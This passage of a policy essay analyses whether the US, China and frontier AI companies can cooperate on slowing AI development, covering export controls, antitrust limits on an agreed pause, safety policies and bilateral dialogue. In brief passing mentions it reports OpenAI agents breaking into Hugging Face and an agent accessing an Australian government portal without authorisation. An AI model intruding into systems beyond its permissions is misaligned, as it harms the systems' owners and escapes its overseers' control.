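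Governments can still use export controls to reciprocate. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China answered in October with much wider controls on rare earths, which many industries need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. Each had identified an action by the other, retaliated, and stopped when the other did. But these regulations were public, so neither side had to prove a secret violation.

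Controls are also slow to take effect, because they stop new chips from arriving but leave China with those it has. Gan assumes that a country's computing power would otherwise double in six months, and that the country needs four times as much computing power to double the speed of its research. If a complete embargo kept computing power constant, the country's own research would be only 29% slower after six months than it would have been without the embargo. China makes some chips itself and smugglers bring in others, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

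Punishment would be faster if chips were sold that stop working unless the seller regularly renews a licence, because the United States could then switch off a particular company's chips soon after a violation. But it could also switch them off in an unrelated dispute, which gives China a strong reason not to depend on them.

### Many developers and open models

Retaliation is easier to focus on a violator when few actors can break the rules. As dangerous models need less computing power, more companies and smaller states will be able to build them. The American and Chinese governments could simplify this by each taking responsibility for everyone on its territory. Each would then need a way to check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, a problem Koopmanschap and Barten do not address.

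Open-weight models make it harder to identify and punish a violator. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it without permission. Chinese companies have released many of the most capable open-weight models. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese model and used it on rented American servers to attack a hospital, knowing the model's origin would do little to establish who was responsible. Punishing China would not stop anyone else from using the copies.

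A model's release is easy to attribute because the developer announces it. An agreement could therefore hold governments responsible for which models their companies release, and leave later misuse to the police. Retaliation might then deter further releases, although it could not undo one that had already happened.

### Who would want to punish?

A government may identify a violator and still do nothing. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The record is more mixed. The United States responded to Russia's breach of New START within months, but it did not withdraw from the 1987 missile treaty until 2019, five years after it first publicly accused Russia of violating it. In Gan's example, a country has at most 12 months to respond before a secret advance becomes decisive.

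With only two leading states, neither can leave the punishment to someone else. But an effective chip embargo also needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies would lose sales. A state could retaliate without allies by resuming AI development, but that would bring back the danger the pause was meant to avoid. A government that finds a secret data centre may also keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose its sources.

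Baker and colleagues mention that governments could avoid some of these problems by treating a refusal to cooperate with monitors as a violation in itself. Everyone can see when a government turns inspectors away, so nobody has to reveal a spy to prove the violation. The case of Iraq shows a risk of this rule, because a government may refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. The rule would be fair only if the inspections were narrow enough for an innocent government to accept.

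## Do the conditions hold among AI companies?

Two American companies can enforce a contract in court, so frontier companies are in anarchy only when their rivals are abroad or when no domestic law applies. But American law may forbid an agreement to slow down AI, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Companies that promised each other to pause might therefore have to rely on reciprocity, as states do, and could also be sued for keeping their promises.

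### What has changed since 2019

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early account of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Safety work takes time and money, so a company that neglects it can reach the market first, and the companies may face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The 2019 paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which match the outcomes of a two-player game. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when everyone does (CC), lose little if others exploit them (CD), gain little by exploiting others (DC), and lose a lot if everyone neglects safety (DD). The fifth factor is trust that the others will cooperate.

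Since then, the companies have become much more worried about mutual defection (DD). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But the rewards for defecting have grown too. In the same article, Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

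In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. If it meant this, it prefers pausing with the others (CC) to continuing while they pause (DC), so for Anthropic the game is a Stag Hunt. The statement is weak evidence because nobody can yet verify such a pause, so Anthropic risked little by making it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

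### Why a pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, and a deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated a pause as a deal to limit output, it would not consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

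The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic in an AI case, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

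The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table, based on Felstead's analysis, compares several versions of the pause.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
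|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Public pressure | Low |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | Their promises to each other | High |
| Congress requires a pause | The law | Very low |

An agreement among the companies needs clear commitments, a way to verify compliance and consequences for defection. These features would help it last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

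Even a modest legal risk could make cooperation unstable. In Axelrod's tournament game, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate, and Tit for Tat is stable if the discount parameter is at least 0.67. If the expected cost of lawsuits reduced the 3 points to 2.75, the parameter would have to be at least 0.82. At 2.5 points, no value below 1 would be enough, because a player would always do better against Tit for Tat by alternating between defection and cooperation.

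AI companies have already been sued over a slowdown they had only discussed. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their case seems weak if the companies only expressed similar views, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A similar case would be much stronger against an agreed pause with auditors and penalties.

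Companies cannot easily get reassurance in advance that working together would be legal under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have withdrawn their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to replace them, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. A company can ask either agency to review a particular plan, but this often takes months, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

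The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a July bill, would give a narrow antitrust exemption to companies that work together on AI security. A company relying on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for that purpose. The exemption seems better suited to sharing information about attacks than to delaying a model. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

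The companies have also asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By early December, Congress had passed no new law on the matter, so a formal agreement to pause remains legally dangerous.

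### What rivals can see, and how they can retaliate

Apart from the legal risk, companies have some advantages over states in cooperating. Only a handful are at the frontier, and they compete continually for customers and staff. Like the large banks in the Mexican debt talks, they expect to keep dealing with each other. If one company releases a model without adequate safeguards, its rivals can find out within days and respond with their next release.

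Even a handful of companies may be too many if one defector can spoil a pause. If four companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping their promise, there would be a 66% chance that all four kept it. With six companies, the chance would be 53%. Automated research could also shorten the shadow of the future for companies, as it could for states.

A more serious problem is that rivals can see released models but not internal ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. An agreement to delay releases would be easy to check, but a company could still use a dangerous model internally to build the next one, which could give it the largest advantage.

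Companies could get around this by letting outsiders inspect them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, as supervisors working inside banks sometimes do. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun. A company should find inspections easier to accept than a government does. It risks losing trade secrets, but it can make evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and sue those who break them.

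Cheating is harder to punish. If a rival cheats, a company can resume its own work, but that brings back the danger, as it would between states. The company can also publicise the violation and hope that customers leave. If several companies agreed to stop dealing with the violator, their agreement might be an illegal boycott, and the Senate bill explicitly excludes boycotts from its exemption.

Amodei relies more on rewards, in what he calls a "race to the top". He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. Mowshowitz warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise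 a practice mainly to get hired. A more important objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it, as Amodei concedes. If even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, copying them will not be enough.

### Pressure from investors

Investors may give a company less reason to think about the distant future. Delaying a model can reduce the next quarter's revenue, and investors cannot see a disaster that the delay prevented. Before their planned share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. As a compromise, it said it would soon release the model widely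 but initially limit the most dangerous capabilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. On 30 November, Amodei confirmed that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence that a listed company can delay its work briefly, but it doesn't show whether shareholders would tolerate a delay that lasted a year while a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

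### What companies have done together

The companies have an organisation that resembles one of Keohane's regimes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are also members. Members can share information through the forum, but it lacks a regulator's powers.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Each company benefits directly from stopping the copying, so this kind of cooperation needs little enforcement. Even so, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes.

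Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's public models to look for problems their own tests might have missed. The tests gave each company useful information about its rival, but not about models the rival had kept private.

AI companies have cooperated more broadly on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They told the American government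 before the public, did not name the algorithms, and withheld their methods.

The joint statement is a better example of cooperation than the earlier warning, because either company could have won attention by publishing its discovery first. If one had published its methods, the other's silence would have protected nobody. But withholding a discovery is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a profitable product, and neither company promised to stop training stronger models. Most of this cooperation is shallow by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It shows that rivals can work together, but is little evidence that they would keep an agreement to pause.

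### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier companies publish policies describing the safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Some policies allow a company to change its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

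Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, but it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises that, regardless of what competitors do, it will pause whenever its safeguards fall short.

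These clauses look like Tit for Tat, since a company responds to a rival's defection by restraining itself less. But lowering safeguards barely harms the rival. Most of the extra risk falls on the public, so the threat gives competitors little reason to cooperate. The clauses mainly protect the company from the CD outcome, in which it is held back by safeguards that its rival lacks.

OpenAI's clause also depends on what a rival releases, so it does not cover dangerous models that a rival uses only internally. Each company decides for itself whether a competitor's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. Bull saw the same difficulty among states, which usually interpret the rules in their own cases.

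Anthropic's offer in June 2026 uses reciprocity in the other direction, by promising restraint if others show it. That is more useful for starting a pause, but companies can still wait for each other indefinitely. Unlike a player using Tit for Tat, Anthropic did not offer to cooperate first. Its six-week delay in training is closer to a cooperative first move, although a rival might use the time to catch up.

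### Calls for a public enforcer

Many people inside the companies have concluded that the companies need the government's help. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026). The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

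The letter asked for the ability to slow down if necessary. Amodei's September essay went further, saying that slowing down was already necessary. He wanted companies to accept evaluators and then coordinate within democratic countries, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He recognised that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but it had no real enforcement.

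In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to accept testing and auditing.
- Evaluators would work inside them with access similar to that of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of building their successors.
- The government would be able to pace frontier development, including by blocking training or releases.

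For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. This would limit a company to four to six generations of models a year, even if AI systems did the remaining work instantly. Amodei rejects a complete pause. He thinks AI can be built safely and will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

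OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, they called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

A law would apply to every American company, so none would have to trust its domestic rivals to keep a promise. The penalties would reduce the gain from defecting, and companies would face little antitrust risk, since obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. But regulators would have to know what companies were doing with their internal models, so the law would depend heavily on the evaluators.

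### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses making small, specialised models could not. The concern is reasonable, because an audit costing $10 million would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would take half the revenue of a startup with $20 million.

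Sacks had already objected in October to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A company with 10,000 H100 chips could reach this threshold in about a month. Sacks is therefore probably right that many more companies would eventually cross it.

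One answer is to apply the most expensive rules only to the most capable systems. Congress could raise the limit over time, or base it on what a model can do. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them, so exempting every small company could miss some of the risks the rules are meant to address.

Amodei's other positions also make it less likely that the plan is merely an attempt to exclude competitors, although it could still have that effect. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should generally be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal government, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company that only wanted to protect its market position would probably have asked for uniform federal rules and protection from lawsuits.

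Sacks had made a different argument in September, when he told Amodei that frontier companies could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). This is true, and Anthropic has since slowed down to a limited extent. But it does not answer the companies' main worry. If one company pauses alone, as Anthropic has pointed out, another takes the lead and development continues. Only a rule that also binds the pausing company's competitors would prevent this.

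### Rivals at home and abroad

When companies ask to be regulated together because none can slow down alone, the government faces the same problem with other countries. If it restrains its own companies, foreign ones may overtake them. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on AI development and warned about China. He said the companies were responsible for making AI safe, which left them with the problem they had asked the government to solve.

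In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described situations like this as two-level games. A government negotiates with other governments while dealing with groups at home, and each affects the other. An agreement with China would make domestic limits easier to pass because it would weaken the argument that China will go ahead anyway. Domestic limits could also make an American promise to China more believable, particularly if evaluators were already working inside the companies.

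How much an American company can safely slow down depends partly on its lead. In Gan's baseline scenario, the follower would need a year to catch up even if the leader stopped, so a single wait of 60 to 90 days would not eliminate the lead, especially since companies could keep using older models for research. But if they had to wait after every new model and China did not, the delays would add up.

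Amodei proposes slowing China as well. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Such measures might make domestic limits safer for the United States and help persuade Congress to accept a slowdown, but they could also give China less reason to join an international agreement, because it wants looser export controls.

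Congress could instead make domestic limits conditional on China's conduct, much as companies have made their safeguards conditional on what rivals do. The limits could lapse if China trained a model above a specified threshold. American companies would then be less likely to be the only ones slowing down. But the government would have to detect the violation, and a mistaken accusation could restart the race at home as well as abroad.

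## Do the United States and China share rules and practices that could govern AI?

The United States and China belong to an international society in Bull's sense. They exchange ambassadors, sign treaties with each other and sit on the UN Security Council. It is less clear whether that society extends to AI. By Bull's definition, the two governments would have to recognise common interests in AI, regard themselves as bound by the same rules, and take part in institutions that make those rules effective. At the end of 2026 they recognise some common interests and have agreed on one fairly clear rule, about nuclear weapons. Their shared institutions for AI are only a few months old.

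### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the round a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted to manage specific risks from AI.

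In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks then lapsed. Xiao Qian, who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI was developing, and also mentioned the growing number of incidents (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

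President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. They proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

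Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. Before the Shenzhen trip, Bessent had pointed out that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

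### Two versions of each agreement

The governments have signed no treaty on AI. They have issued separate accounts of what they agreed, and the table compares them.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks will aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI, with no stated scope |
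| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in any major military operation | The countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

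Only the Lima commitment is the same in both accounts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts side by side, and they are similar enough that officials probably negotiated them together. But they use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese text nevertheless says "AI" throughout.

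The choice of the term "SI incident" is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if someone has to decide whether an event falls under the agreement. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition no such incident has ever happened.

The gap is wider for Shenzhen. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broader version cannot be meant literally, because the American navy has had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since 1980. The narrower one lets each government decide which actions are major. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but its account does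 not mention military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

China may well accept the rule that Bessent described. But only the United States has said so, and it is hard to hold China to a rule that it has not stated publicly.

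### Have the dialogue and the channel begun to work?

The dialogue has begun modestly. China's commerce ministry said officials held the first round in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It is less clear whether the round promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a session of officials.

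*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would be useful, and fairly safe for both, because a government can describe how it tests for a danger without revealing what its best models can do. It would also give technical staff in both countries a reason to keep meeting.

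The channel is less developed. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz had also questioned which incidents would be serious enough to report. The encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December, for example, endanger both Chinese and American networks, but they are a discovery rather than an accident, and the governments have published nothing on whether a discovery calls for an alert.

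Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline was first put to serious use four years later, during the Six-Day War, so a quiet start is little evidence that a channel will fail. The history of American and Chinese hotlines is less encouraging. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. This seems right, because an official who has never spoken to the person at the other end has little reason to believe an awkward explanation.

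### Common interests and mutual suspicion

Officials in both countries name some of the same dangers. In May Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, and in September Xi proposed that the two countries jointly guard against malicious use of AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects Chinese specialists' views from around the time of the May summit. Xiao warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, feared that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies.

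These specialists do not speak for the Chinese government, and each government has also treated warnings about AI as a trick. Trump called fears that AI threatens human existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state media accused Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments softened their language before the September summit, but neither will give up much to avoid a danger it suspects the other of inventing.

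They may also want the talks for different reasons. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Two governments can both want to meet even if each hopes mainly to learn about the other.

The common interest therefore seems strong enough for what Bull called rules of coexistence, but too weak for a joint slowdown. Xiao thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers to focus on narrow issues where the two countries clearly share the risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and autonomous systems that escape control among those issues, but warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.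 President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### Rules that both already accept

The nuclear rule is the best example of an AI rule that both governments have stated in the same terms. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022, so Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty that has not made one. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes bringing in the other nuclear powers and working out detailed limits. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so someone has to decide how much a computer may filter, rank or recommend before the human's decision becomes a formality.

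This rule is shallow by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because no leader wants to hand nuclear launch to a machine. Outsiders also cannot check whether one has. The rule still has some value because it gives officers and engineers in both countries a principle to cite when someone proposes to automate another step.

Older rules also cover part of what AI can do. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed. One is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese network, the case would come close to what this norm covers. But the norm applies only when a state knows about the operation. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself did not know at first what its agents were doing, so the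 US government could hardly have known either. AI agents make such accidents more common, and the norm, which was written for governments that harbour hackers, sets no standard for how carefully a government must supervise its companies.

In 2024 the General Assembly also adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. Each government supported the other's text. Neither resolution is binding, and the two governments have since come to disagree more about how much the UN should do.

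### Bull's eight functions

Bull thought rules become effective only if someone performs eight functions. The table applies them to AI between the United States and China.

| Function | Who performs it for AI | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The two presidents, in separate statements; the UN General Assembly, in non-binding resolutions | One clear rule, on nuclear weapons |
| Communicating them | Both governments, in summaries and speeches | Partly, since their accounts often differ |
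| Administering them | Finance and trade officials, who run the dialogue; each government at home | Barely begun |
| Interpreting them | Each government for itself | No shared definition of an incident or a major military action |
| Enforcing them | Nobody; existing export controls do not depend on compliance | Not at all |
| Legitimising them | The UN's AI panel and dialogue; each government's own diplomacy | Disputed |
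| Adapting them | The presidents, at repeated summits | Some, if China confirms the military rule |
| Protecting them | The presidents, through a trade truce and military crisis communications | Some, but it depends on two people |

The lack of enforcement matters least at present, because the rules so far require little that either government would want to refuse. Interpretation is a more urgent weakness. When something goes wrong, officials will have only hours to decide whether it was an accident, whether to report it and whether to believe the other side's report, and the two governments have no agreed terms for these decisions.

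Giving the dialogue to trade officials helps because they meet regularly and can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs. But it also means that an argument over soybeans or chips can interrupt talks about safety. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the American government tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the restrictions to test the détente. The presidents met anyway, which is mild evidence that the arrangement can survive some friction.

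The UN General Assembly has created two bodies that could make rules on AI more legitimate. In August 2025 it set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to assess the evidence on risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. Neither body can make binding rules, but they are valuable because governments such as Kenya's and Indonesia's can hear the evidence from people whom the United States and China did not choose alone.

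The United States has resisted this role for the UN. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China says the UN should be the main channel. In September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the new bilateral dialogue was a shift towards the American approach and would be enough to govern AI globally (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Guo repeated China's position on the UN and said China was also willing to talk to the United States. He did not say what should happen if the two processes produced different rules.

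### Can two powers set the rules for everyone?

Bull expected the great powers to help manage international society, but only if other states accepted their special role. He thought the great powers should avoid defining that role too formally, avoid conspicuous acts of disorder, and satisfy some of the weaker states' demands for change.

The Nonproliferation Treaty shows that rival powers can agree on rules and get most other states to accept them. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. In return, those members gained a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Almost every state eventually joined. India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in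 1974.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty only if it restricted other countries. Washington and Beijing could set up a telephone line without Brazil's approval, but a rule that stopped Brazil from training powerful models or downloading Chinese ones would need Brazil's consent, and its government would ask what it would get in return.

Chinese views differ on how far the United States and China should lead AI governance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argues that only these two countries have the resources and influence to lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai accepts the need for bilateral talks but says governance must include the Global South and must not become a closed club. She also says China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. The Chinese foreign ministry combines the two positions, describing the countries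 as leading AI powers that need to cooperate for the benefit of everyone (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States can oppose such rules and still want an incident channel, but it cannot easily ask other states to follow restrictions that it says nobody should impose on it.

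Other countries have said they do not want to choose between the two powers or leave the governance of AI to them. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that own the largest data centres). The following month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in New Delhi that a handful of countries should not decide the future of AI. The EU already has its own rules for companies that sell AI in Europe, wherever they are based.

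The condition about disorder is awkward for the United States. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal in Australia, an American ally. Nobody suggests that the US government ordered the intrusion, but a great power that cannot keep its own companies' systems out of an ally's computers has a weaker claim to manage the risks for everyone else.

The two governments can probably set rules for each other without much objection. They could also lead other states towards stricter rules if they offered access to useful models and chips and let those states shape the terms. An agreement between them to keep the technology scarce would be hard to distinguish from a cartel.

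### Does AI make anarchy harder to bear?

Bull thought states could live without a common government partly because, unlike individuals, they were hard to destroy quickly and did not have to fear every weaker neighbour. AI could affect both conditions.

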